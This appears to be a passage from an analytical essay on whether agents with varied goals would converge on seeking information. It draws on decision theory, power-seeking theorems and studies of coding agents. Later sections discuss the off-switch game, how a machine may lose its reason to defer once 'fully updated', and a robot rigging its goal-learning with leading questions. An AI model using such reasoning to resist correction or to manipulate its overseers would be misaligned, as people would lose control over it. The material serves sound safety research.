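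| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying the $100 on tails is the better policy. But suppose the agent sees tails, revises its beliefs, and then does whatever now looks best. It can no longer win the $10,000, and paying would only lose it $100, so it refuses. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets nothing on heads either. It would do better if it had to commit before seeing the coin, and by its own calculation it should be willing to pay up to $4,950 before the toss to avoid seeing how the coin lands.

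Good's proof doesn't apply here because it assumes the agent can choose separately after each observation. The best result is $10,000 on heads and $0 on tails, which would average $5,000, but no policy achieves both because what the agent would do on tails determines what it gets on heads.

People disagree about whether the agent should pay, because the $100 buys nothing once the coin has landed tails, but agents who pay end up richer on average. In this puzzle, though, an agent that keeps to its policy has no reason to avoid looking at the coin, because it won't reconsider the policy when it sees tails. It needs to know how the coin landed, since its policy is to pay only on tails.

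## Whether agents with different goals would all seek information

Except in special cases where an agent does better not to look, free information never makes an agent's prospects worse. But agents with different goals may still behave differently, because a fact that harms none of them may be useful to only a few. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) provides a way to work out what most goals favour, which is needed to say how far agents would converge. The paper is mainly about power, but its framework also covers information.

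### Agents with goals drawn at random

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points in the tree the agent chooses a branch, at others chance determines the branch, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do wherever it has a choice, which fixes the probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a *lottery*. The agent's options at any point are the lotteries it can still bring about.

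Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goal can treat its utilities as if they had come from a random draw. Tarsney doesn't choose a particular distribution for the draw. He requires only that:

- swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely, so that no outcome has a head start
- no range of possible utilities has zero probability
- the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others

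He then defines three degrees of convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between two situations, one of which ranks higher by some standard, such as power. The standard is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. An agent with no preference between two options picks one at random.

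### Why free information never removes an option

Suppose an agent is at a station in Brussels, where two unmarked trains are waiting. One is going to Ghent and the other to Bruges, and each is equally likely to be on the left. The agent can board either train or stay in Brussels. It can also read a departures board first, which has no downside.

Without reading the board, the agent can stay where it is or board a train that is equally likely to go to Ghent or Bruges. If it reads the board, it can go to any of the three cities for certain. It can still get the even chance by boarding the left-hand train whatever the board shows.

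Tarsney argues that an agent that learns something for free can always act as it would have without learning it, so every lottery available before is still available. He notes that this is closely related to Good's theorem, but his argument is about the agent's options rather than any particular utilities. He proves that if one situation offers every lottery that another does, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other, and more likely if it also offers extra lotteries. Free information that adds new lotteries is therefore strictly convergent.

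In the station example, if there are no ties, the agent reads the board with probability 5/6, or about 83%. With probability 2/3 it likes Ghent or Bruges best, and it reads the board because it gains by doing so. With probability 1/3 it likes Brussels best and stays whether or not it reads the board, so it reads the board half the time, which adds the remaining 1/6.

If information bears on every outcome, every agent that prefers one outcome to another will seek it. Suppose an agent must take one of three unmarked trains, which go to Ghent, Bruges and Antwerp. Without the departure board, it has a one in three chance of reaching each city, whichever train it takes. With the board, it can choose its destination, so every agent that prefers any of these cities to another will read the board. In Tarsney's terms, the old lottery lies in the *interior* of the new set of available lotteries, so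 the agent can improve on it whichever cities it prefers.

His proofs also imply that agents may give something up for a larger set of lotteries. In the two-train example, suppose the agent values Ghent at 1, Brussels at 0.6 and Bruges at 0. Without information, it should stay in Brussels. If it can read the board, it can expect a value of 1, so it should accept a risk of up to 40% of being sent to Bruges in order to read it.

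### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell had proved a more general result in the early 1950s, comparing two *experiments*, meaning any sources of evidence. One experiment is more informative than another if adding random noise to its results can reproduce the other's results. By Blackwell's theorem, as *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) states it, this is true exactly when the first experiment gives at least as high an expected payoff in every decision problem.

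Suppose one station sign is right 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. If a traveller read the better sign and reversed its message at random one time in eight, she would be right with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, the same as with the worse sign. She would never have a reason to do this, but because she could, the better sign is at least as useful to her as the worse one, whatever her goals. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) gives the general form of this argument, in which the decision-maker uses the real signal to draw a fictitious one and then acts on the fictitious one.

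The less obvious half of the theorem is that if no amount of noise can turn the first experiment into the second, the second is strictly better in some decision problem. So either one experiment is at least as good as the other for every goal, or each is better for some goals.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives another simple case in which the order is fixed. Observing two things is more informative than observing only one of them, so a traveller who can see both the board and the signs on the trains is at least as well off as one who can see only the board. Complete information ranks highest, since an agent that knows the true state can simulate any other source.

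### How this compares with power and resources

Given the usual premises, these results imply that no goal gives an agent reason to refuse free information. Results about power, on any broad definition of power, allow many exceptions. Suppose one ticket lets an agent choose between Ghent and Bruges, while another sends it to Liège or Namur on the toss of a coin. By one of Tarsney's broader definitions, the first ticket gives the agent more power because it gives more control over where the agent goes, even though the two tickets lead to different cities. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the first ticket. If the four utilities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, it does so about 71% of the time. But an agent that prefers both Liège and Namur to the other two cities will take the second ticket.

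The best-known theorems about power also have exceptions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) measures a state's power roughly by how well an agent could do from there on average, over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The paper proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions, but not all, make it optimal to keep options open. Environments where someone can shut the agent down often have these symmetries.

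The theorem, however, concerns optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process, where the agent always sees which state it is in. Such an agent has nothing to learn, so a step taken purely to find out about the environment would be useless to it. The theorem therefore gives no direct support to the claim about information, although people often discuss the two together.

More resources can benefit every agent that prefers some outcomes to others, while information often helps only some agents and leaves the rest indifferent, like the one that wants to stay in Brussels. Suppose an agent can reach whichever of three outcomes it aims for with probability 0.6, and otherwise gets one of the other two at random. If more money raised this probability to 0.7, every agent with a preference among the outcomes would gain. Tarsney allows that all-purpose resources might work like this, but says that the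 assumption is considerably idealised.

Indifference makes predictions from Blackwell's theorem hard to test. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) considers an observer who sees which sources of information someone chooses. If each choice shows only that the person liked the chosen source at least as much as the alternatives, no series of choices could contradict Blackwell's ordering, because the person might be indifferent to information altogether. The observer learns more if the person gives something up to get the source.

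### Different goals need different facts

Suppose a sealed parcel contains a vase that is either blue or white and either heavy or light, and the four combinations are equally likely. One test shows the colour and another shows the weight. Four people have to do something with the vase:

- a florist has to send flowers that match the colour
- a shopfitter has to put up a shelf that suits the weight
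- a buyer has to order an identical vase
- a clerk has to post the parcel today

Each gets a payoff of 1 for doing the job correctly and 0 otherwise. Their expected payoffs are as follows:

| | No test | Colour test | Weight test | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shopfitter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Buyer | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clerk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the theorem requires, everyone does at least as well with both tests as with one or none. But neither test alone is better for everyone. Adding noise to a report of the colour can't turn it into a useful report of the weight, so Blackwell's order doesn't rank the two tests. An observer who knows only that one of these people will choose a single test can't predict which test it will be.

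If each test lowers the payoff by 0.1, each of the four people does something different. The florist tests the colour, the shopfitter tests the weight, the buyer does both tests, and the clerk does neither. Three of the four plans now contain an information step. So most good plans can contain such a step even when agents with different goals have little in common.

An instrument that is generally better may still not suit everyone. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) explains that two experiments can be impossible to rank because some decision depends on telling two particular states apart. For example, a kitchen scale accurate to a gram but limited to five kilograms is better than a bathroom scale for most cooks, but useless for checking that a suitcase weighs less than 20 kilograms.

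An observer can rank more sources of information if the agents' goals have something in common. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* describes an order that the statistician Erich Lehmann introduced in 1988 for decisions in which both states and actions run from low to high, and higher actions suit higher states. One example is deciding how much food to cook for an unknown number of guests. Lehmann's order requires agreement among fewer decision-makers than Blackwell's, so it ranks more pairs of sources.

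### Why power can't always rank an agent's options

Tarsney proves a similar limit for power. Suppose a raffle will send an agent to one of four cities. The agent can have one of two advantages:

- *Strike out a city*: it removes one city, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
- *Favour a city*: it raises the probability of one city to 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6.

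An easily pleased agent gives three of the cities a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. It gets an expected utility of 1 by striking out the fourth, but only 5/6 by favouring one of the good cities. A fussy agent gives one city a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It gets 1/3 by striking out a city it dislikes and 1/2 by favouring the one it likes. Tarsney's conditions are consistent with most random agents being easily pleased, and also with most being fussy. He concludes that no standard can rank every pair of situations and be even weakly convergent if its strict rankings must also make the higher-ranked situation more likely.

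The same difference affects which information agents want. In an unfamiliar town, an easily pleased diner mainly wants to know which restaurant failed its hygiene inspection, while a fussy one wants to know which has an outstanding cook.

Tarsney thinks power will predict more about agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome at will. Such a position is at least nearly as good as any other for every goal. Information is similar. The four people with the vase disagree about the two tests, but none has a reason to refuse free access to someone who can answer any question about the vase. A general source of information, such as a good library, therefore attracts agents with more kinds of goals than a specialised one does.

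Costs reduce the appeal of any source. Return to the two unmarked trains, and suppose that the agent's utilities for the three cities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Reading the board now lowers the agent's utility by a fixed amount:

| Cost of reading the board | Probability that a random agent reads it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% |
| Almost nothing | 67% |
| 0.05 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 41% |
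| 0.2 | 22% |

The first drop occurs because indifferent agents no longer read the board, and the later ones occur because some agents would gain too little from reading it. When reading the board lowers an agent's utility by only a tenth of the range of utilities, most agents don't read it. They get a good enough result, on average, by staying in Brussels or taking a train without checking the board.

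### Whether something else would work better

A convergent strategy must beat every alternative for most goals, including alternatives nobody has mentioned yet, so it isn't enough to show that the strategy is better than doing nothing. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket. That ticket would help her get there, but if another seller offers tickets for $400, the expensive one isn't part of her best plan.

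An agent may do better by gathering information than by guessing, yet do better still with a plan that doesn't need the information. Suppose a man wants to hang a picture and doesn't know whether the wall is brick or plaster. The right fixing is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so a guess with even odds is worth 5. A detector that identifies the material costs 2, so testing first is worth 8. But the shop also sells a hook that works equally well on both kinds of wall and is worth 9 after its price, so he should buy the hook without testing the wall.

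In this way, people often avoid learning things. They take an umbrella without checking the forecast, leave an hour early without looking up the traffic, or buy insurance without estimating the risk in detail. All of these depend on earlier knowledge, just as someone has to know that the hook works on both walls, but the man's own plan includes no step for gathering information.

Arbital adds that broad strategies are more likely than narrow ones to be part of the best plan for most goals. Getting resources somehow probably is, whereas getting them by mining with pickaxes probably isn't. Similarly, it is safe to predict that an agent with a long and unfamiliar project will learn something relevant at some point. Predicting that it will run a large experiment first is much riskier, because the agent might do better to ask an expert, use existing records, or start work and correct mistakes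 along the way.

An agent follows a convergent strategy only when it helps achieve the agent's goal. Arbital compares this to a chess program that usually protects its pawns because that usually helps it win, but sacrifices a pawn whenever that gives it a better chance of checkmate. Similarly, an agent that normally gathers information before acting will stop when gathering more no longer helps.

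### Counting goals and counting plans

The word "most" can apply either to goals or to plans. Arbital applies it to goals, and suggests calling a strategy convergent if it seems to be part of the best plan an agent could find for at least 90% of utility functions. The results of Tarsney and of Turner and colleagues are also about goals. The claim that most good plans include an information step is about plans, so it needs a different argument. If an agent wants to go to Ghent, nearly every good plan may include finding out which train goes there, but perhaps no good plan would include that step if the agent wants to stay in Brussels.

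Anyone who counts plans must also say what makes a plan good. Suppose a cyclist has forgotten the six-digit number that opens her lock, and the number is 482913. The plan "dial 482913" would succeed, and it is shorter than any plan that begins with looking for the card with the number on it. If good plans were those that would in fact work, many of the shortest and simplest ones would have no step for gathering information, because they would already contain the answer.

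To the cyclist, however, "dial 482913" is one guess among a million. The claim about information makes sense only if plans are judged by their expected utility given what the agent believes when it makes them. By that standard, looking for the card is a much better plan, even though the guess would have got her home sooner.

Predicting what an agent will do from a claim about plans also requires an assumption about how the agent chooses among them. One cyclist may be willing to search her flatmate's room for the card, while another rules this out and phones the flatmate first. The same good plans exist for both, but they choose differently because they reject different things. Her circumstances, such as whether the flatmate answers, determine how much the second cyclist loses by being considerate, but whether she accepts that loss depends on how she chooses.

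This limits how confidently one can infer that an unknown agent will take a certain step because most good plans for a task include it. The inference is fairly safe for steps that few agents have a reason to object to, such as glancing at a sign, but weaker for steps that many agents would refuse to take.

### Information as a means and curiosity as an end

An agent can seek information without a separate drive for knowledge, just as a traveller can buy a plane ticket without a drive to buy tickets. Arbital gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a system would calculate the value of learning particular facts and learn the ones likely to lead to more paperclips.

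People do seem to have such a drive. According to Arbital, this is because natural selection acted for a long time on organisms that learned from reward and punishment before any of their descendants could plan far ahead. An animal that can't work out when a fact will be useful may still do well if it enjoys exploring. Richard Ngo has pointed out that training could have a similar effect on an AI system.

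A planner that seeks information only to make better decisions would behave like a curious agent in many situations, so an observer needs cases in which they act differently to tell them apart. Suppose learning a fact uses up 1 unit of utility and can't affect any later decision. The planner won't learn it, but an agent that gets 3 units of utility from learning something new will. If the planner needs to count the same box of screws five times to be sure of an order, it will, while a curious agent may lose interest after the first count.

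An agent whose final goal is learning might also have convergent instrumental goals, such as surviving, getting resources and keeping its options open, for much the same reasons as other agents. Turner and colleagues cite research on Atari video games in which staying alive helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one trying to satisfy its curiosity. An agent with this final goal would also lack one of the planner's reasons to stop gathering information, because it could still value new facts after finishing every practical task.

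If many AI systems turned out to seek information widely, this could be because it helped them achieve their different goals or because similar training had made them curious. Only the first would be instrumental convergence. Curiosity from training could make the systems more alike than expected from their other goals, and more inclined to collect facts they didn't need.

### What the sceptics accept

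In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also studies an agent whose desires are drawn at random, and finds much less convergence than Bostrom claimed. He proves that in a single choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, so any bias must come from having more than two options or from what happens later. He finds that the agent tends to favour options that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires, or that allow it more choices later.

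One of his examples shows the last of these. Each day an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten different prizes and the agent's desires are random, the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will pass up the first prize 90% of the time.

Gallow doesn't find a bias towards cognitive enhancement. He argues that an agent can't easily predict what it will choose after its mind has improved, so improving it may leave more to chance. This argument is less convincing when the agent is only learning an ordinary fact. Suppose an agent wants to go to Ghent and is about to read the departures board. It can't predict which train it will board, but it can predict that it will end up in Ghent. If it instead picks a train without reading the board, it knows which train it will board but not where it will end up.

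He also thinks that realistic models should let an agent care about how it reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. Some agents would then prefer not to know something. In the station example, suppose the agent gives each city two independent random values, one for going there after reading the board and one for going there without reading it. It may now prefer ending up in Ghent by surprise to choosing Ghent. The probability that it reads the board falls from 83% to about 65%. Tarsney suggests that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to dislike a certain kind of action than to like it. This is consistent with the calculation, in which the agent is still more likely to read the board than not, because reading it lets the agent choose its destination.

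Gallow's more general objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He writes that being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Some people reply that pursuing such things would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already depends on an assumption about what the agent wants. The same objection applies to the table above, which is based on the assumption that every random agent disliked reading the board equally.

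Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related distinction and adds a further step. He separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things would help agents reach a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

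He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Agents usually want several things at once, so even if something would help with one of their goals, they won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get it.

The first two claims largely hold for information. Getting it often takes little time or effort, and rarely requires an agent to sacrifice anything else it cares about. The objections are stronger for large investigations, and for facts that an agent could learn only by harming someone. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for the agent to improve its mind or build advanced technology first, because the person would have to wait longer. The agent may still need to find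 out where the milk is, but a longer investigation would delay the delivery.

### Bostrom's exceptions and his special case

Bostrom had already qualified his claim about knowledge. Besides the resources that learning takes and the option of relying on experts, he mentions agents that have a final goal of not knowing certain facts. An agent can also have social reasons not to know something, such as wanting to make a commitment that others will trust. He thinks such considerations often matter to people, because much of what they could learn is irrelevant to their goals, and making commitments or satisfying others is often more important to them than a small gain in knowledge.

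Bostrom also expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly if it could always use more resources to further its goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Enhancement might then give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. This depends on the agent's goals and position as well as on the usefulness of knowledge, so an agent with a modest task and many equally capable rivals would have much less to gain.

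### Whether seeking information means seeking power

Tarsney treats information as a kind of power because it increases what an agent can bring about. In this sense, a passenger gains power by reading a departures board. But most people who worry about AI systems seeking power mean that a system might take control away from people. An argument that moves from the first meaning to the second needs more premises.

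An agent can have power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, so all of them have complete power over the pizza at once. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way to each other.

Information is often easy to share. One passenger learning the platform number doesn't stop the others from learning it. But some facts are valuable mainly because other people don't know them, like the contents of a will before the heirs have agreed to share the estate. Other facts, such as passwords, give whoever learns them control over something that belongs to someone else. An observer who knows that an agent wants to see a timetable can therefore infer little about whether it would steal a password.

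The way an agent gets information can also be more dangerous than the information itself. Thorstad quotes a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a superintelligent system that has to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. It reads all the medical literature and comes up with millions of compounds to try. Then it gives every living person tumours, because that is the quickest way to test the compounds. The system's goal is admirable, but the experiment it runs to gather information is its most harmful act.

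Thorstad doubts that a highly capable system would make this mistake. He put the case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which rejected the experiment on the grounds that its purpose was to reduce suffering and save lives. He takes this as a sign that modern systems can understand a badly stated goal as people meant it. This is weak evidence about how a system would act, since a system can describe the right choice when asked and then choose differently when carrying out a task. But Russell's story doesn't show that a system is likely to run the experiment either, because it requires one that gives almost no weight to anything except speed.

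Power-seeking theorems don't settle whether agents with different goals would all seek information. Thorstad raised five challenges to the leading theorems in 2024, and Tarsney objects that they rely on fairly specific assumptions about agents' goals and surroundings. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble goals chosen at random. Real systems might have values that predictably make them avoid power, or use it well.

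There is therefore stronger reason to expect widespread information-seeking than to expect AI systems to disempower people, and the first expectation gives only limited support to the second. A capable system will probably seek facts that bear on its task. This is harmless if the facts are in a public timetable, but if they are in someone's private files, whether it is harmful depends on how much weight the system gives to permission compared with finishing the task.

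## How AI agents ask, search and probe

If capable agents tend to seek facts relevant to their tasks, current AI agents should already do so to some extent. An AI *agent* here is usually a language model that can use tools, such as a file search, and keeps choosing actions until it judges the task finished. The best records of this behavior come from coding agents, which repair software. The agent starts with a description of a fault and a copy of the program, and every file it opens or changes is recorded.

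### Reading before editing

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sorted the actions in 143,209 runs by 117 language models. They used fixed rules, which agreed with a panel of six AI models about the main type of action 82% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the company Anthropic, they compared several settings of *reasoning effort*, which controls how hard the model works on a problem. The averages per run on 110 repairs were:

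| | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 27.1 |
| Changing files | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Running tests | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Runs that reviewed the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 66.8% |

Exploring and reading made up about half of all actions at both settings. Running a test also gathers information, so such steps probably made up well over half of a typical run.

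This fits the claim that most good plans include a step for gathering information, but unfamiliar software is an easy case for that claim because an agent can't do the job until it has found the right place in the code. Badertdinov and Golubev also warn that models may have been trained on some of the tasks, which would reduce how much information they need to gather.

It is harder to establish whether gathering more information makes agents more successful. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 repairs. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be perfect). An agent built on Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15%. Agents built on the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly 80%, and one of them waited about nine steps before editing. But the newer model is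 also a better programmer, so the longer wait may not explain its higher score.

The same study includes 12 faults that none of the agents repaired, although each needed only a small change to a single file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases, but in ten they misjudged where or how much to change the code, often treating a symptom instead of the cause. Since they had already found the relevant code, it isn't clear that more searching would have helped.

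An agent that weighed the value of each observation would spend longer looking when it had more to learn. Mehtiyev and Assunção found no sign of this when they compared tasks with short and long correct repairs. Each of six agents made its first edit at about the same point in both cases. However, an agent can't know the length of the correct repair in advance, and the 12 unsolved faults show that short repairs can be hard. All 19 agents did take more steps in total on tasks that fewer agents solved.

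Agents can also do equally well with different habits. Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of agents that used the same tools and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed measurably on at least two of six habits, such as the share of actions spent exploring or the number of tests. For instance, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both completed one repair in all five attempts, though Opus averaged 25.4 exploring and reading actions and Sol 4.6. But Opus made many narrow searches, while Sol could display 800 lines at a time, and exploration took up almost the same share of their actions (38% and 40%). The number of exploring and reading actions is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent learned.

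AI agents often reread what they have already seen. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), 44% to 48% of file reads by specially trained coding models were of something the model had already read in the same run. Some of this rereading is sensible, since the model may have changed the file after first reading it. The people copying coloured blocks often looked back too.

### Habits that come from prompts and training

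None of these counts shows that the model itself saw a need for information. The software that connects a model to its tools begins each run with a *prompt*, a set of written instructions. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare the prompts of two such frameworks. OpenHands' prompt has 5,602 characters and sets out an eight-phase workflow. SWE-agent's has about 350 and includes an instruction to find and read the relevant code before editing, so a model that reads first may only be following that instruction.

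The choice of framework mattered less for the stronger of two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 20 percentage points more tasks with OpenHands than with SWE-agent, while Claude 4 Sonnet solved only about 4 points more and behaved much the same with both. Stronger models may need less guidance, but the comparison didn't test them without any, because both frameworks provide some.

Training also affects these habits. *SWE-Trail* compares two versions of a model trained on different sets of example runs. The version whose examples contained fewer repeated reads also repeated fewer reads on new tasks, though the difference was at most 1.5 percentage points. So an agent may look things up because similar behaviour was common in its training examples, whether or not it can judge how useful a particular lookup is.

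### Exploring without being told to

Bandit problems, such as the choice between the two cafés, are a cleaner test because the experimenter writes the whole prompt and can compare the model with methods known to explore well.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). They tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many prompts, and only one combination of model and prompt led to satisfactory exploration. It used GPT-4, with an instruction to reason step by step and a running summary of the results.

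*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compares models given only a general objective with models explicitly told to explore. The first group often settled early on a worse option. Settling can be the right choice when few rounds remain, as it was for the man with 11 lunches left, but the paper interprets it here as a sign that the models hadn't inferred the need to explore.

Models explore better when the task is to propose options worth trying. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tests exploration and exploitation separately. In the exploration task, the model had to suggest a few candidates from a very large range of possible actions. Several kinds of prompt led to fairly good exploration compared with simple alternatives. The model's general knowledge probably helps here, because the model can rule out most actions without trying them. According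 to *Semantic Bandits* (2026), such knowledge can also bias exploration, because models have expectations about what the options mean.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in the 2024 and 2025 tests, so the results may not hold for the newest ones. The results do show that a system can have a lot of information about exploration and still not explore. Bostrom's argument depends on an agent recognizing that a means is useful, which these models often seem not to have done.

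### Whether agents ask people

An agent that lacks a fact can sometimes get it by asking the person who set the task. Coding agents seem less ready to ask than to read documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) counts 109 failures where the agent first tried to recover by reading documentation and nine where it first tried asking the user.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests models on repair tasks with details missing from the instructions. Interacting with a user about the incomplete instructions improved the models' results by up to 74% compared with working alone. However, the models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones and often didn't notice that details were missing.

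*CONTRA* (2026) reports a similar weakness in methods that let the model decide whether to ask. These methods often miss necessary questions. Another method has the model write several programs for the same request and ask a question if the programs behave differently. This is close to a test for relevant information, but it produces many unnecessary questions, perhaps because programs can differ in ways the user doesn't care about. *CONTRA* adds a filter to remove such questions. With a limit of five questions per task, it struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5.

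Developers can also train a model to ask useful questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), the training favoured questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's score of 36.8% on incomplete repair tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

Some tests instruct the agent to ask questions. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the instructions require the agent to clarify critical details with a simulated client before it writes any code. The prompt in *ClarEval* (2026) tells the agent to ask whenever a task is ambiguous. A good score on either test would show that an agent can ask useful questions, but not that it would think to ask without the instruction.

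### Asking as a decision

Asking a person is an information step like any other, and one can calculate its value in the same way. Suppose an office agent has drafted a reply to a customer. It thinks that sending the reply would be worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. It can do one of three things:

- *Send the reply*: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- *Delete the reply*: 0
- *Let the owner decide*: if she knows whether the reply is good, she sends it only when it is, so this is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6

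Letting her decide is worth 4 more than sending the reply at once. This choice is a small version of the one in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016), a model of why a machine might allow a person to switch it off. The machine moves first and can act without oversight, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to stop it. If its goal is to do what the person wants but it is unsure what that is, it can gain by waiting, because the person's choice depends on something the machine doesn't know.

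People make mistakes, however. If the owner misjudges the reply with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad, letting her decide is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. In general, if the agent gives the reply a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is at least one half, it should let her decide when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that she is less likely to misjudge the reply than the agent is to be wrong in sending it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any machine beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

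Asking for advice is safer for the agent than handing over the decision. Suppose the owner is wrong 45% of the time. If she advises against sending the reply, the agent's probability that it is good should fall only from 0.6 to about 0.55, so the agent would send it anyway. Her advice doesn't improve the agent's expected result, but as Good's theorem implies, it does no harm. If the agent has to obey her, its expected result falls from 2 to 1.5. The value of information can therefore explain why an agent would listen to almost anyone, but it gives the agent reason to accept a person's control only when that person's judgement is good enough.

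Later work has changed the game's assumptions. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, consider people who reason imperfectly and whose payoff falls when they send the machine a message. They still find that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent repeatedly chooses between acting on its own and asking. It asks because of the rewards it has learned to expect, and does not need built-in uncertainty about what the person wants. An agent trained this way might defer to people even when it had nothing to learn from them.

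### When the person has nothing left to teach

In the example, the judgement of an owner who never errs is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) to an agent that would otherwise send the reply. This value is 4 when *p* is 0.6, 1 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.1 when *p* is 0.99. If each question causes a delay that lowers the result by 0.5, the agent should stop asking once *p* rises above 0.95.

A machine that defers to people in order to learn from them loses that reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Critics of the off-switch argument call this the *problem of fully updated deference*. The machine can reach this point without being certain of anything. If it can predict exactly what the owner would decide, it learns nothing from hearing her decision, even if both of them are still unsure whether the reply is good.

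*The Off-Switch Game* considers, in a footnote, the idea that a machine that knew exactly what a person wanted wouldn't need an off switch, because it would always do what she wanted. This is reassuring only if the machine has learned the right thing. Suppose an agent's designers assumed that owners want either quick replies or polite ones, but this owner mainly wants accurate ones. After watching her for a year, the agent might be almost sure that she wants quick replies. It would then regard her attempts to stop it as mistakes, and no further evidence could lead it to conclude that she wants accuracy, because its designers left out that possibility.

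The game gives designers a reason to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, since it shows that such machines can have a reason to accept correction. It doesn't show that the machines will keep that reason until their mistakes have been fixed.

### Steering the answer

An agent that learns its goal from a person may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, shows that agents that act on what they have learned so far while still learning their goal may manipulate the learning, refuse to learn, or go through the process of learning something they already know.

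For example, suppose a household robot has time either to dig the garden or to tidy the kitchen. It can score at most 4 if its goal is a dug garden, because digging is hard for it, and at most 10 if its goal is a tidy kitchen. It scores 0 for doing the job that isn't its goal. Its owner is equally likely to want either job done. The robot can ask a neutral question, which the owner will answer truthfully, or a leading question, to which the owner will always reply "the kitchen".

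How the robot should ask depends on how its designers have defined its goal:

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is whatever the owner answers | 7 | 10 |
| The goal is what the owner wanted before the question | 7 | 5 |

In the first row, the robot gains 3 by steering the owner towards the easier job. In the second, the answer is only evidence about a fact that the question can't change. A leading question then gives no evidence, because the owner gives the same reply whichever job is right. The robot's best plan is then to tidy the kitchen, which is the right job half the time.

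Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't push it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns its goal only by learning facts about its environment. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and that the reverse holds when the range of possible environments is rich enough. A designer who wants a machine to ask honest questions therefore needs to define its goal by something its questions can't change. This is difficult in practice because what people want changes when someone asks them about it.

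### Information sought without permission

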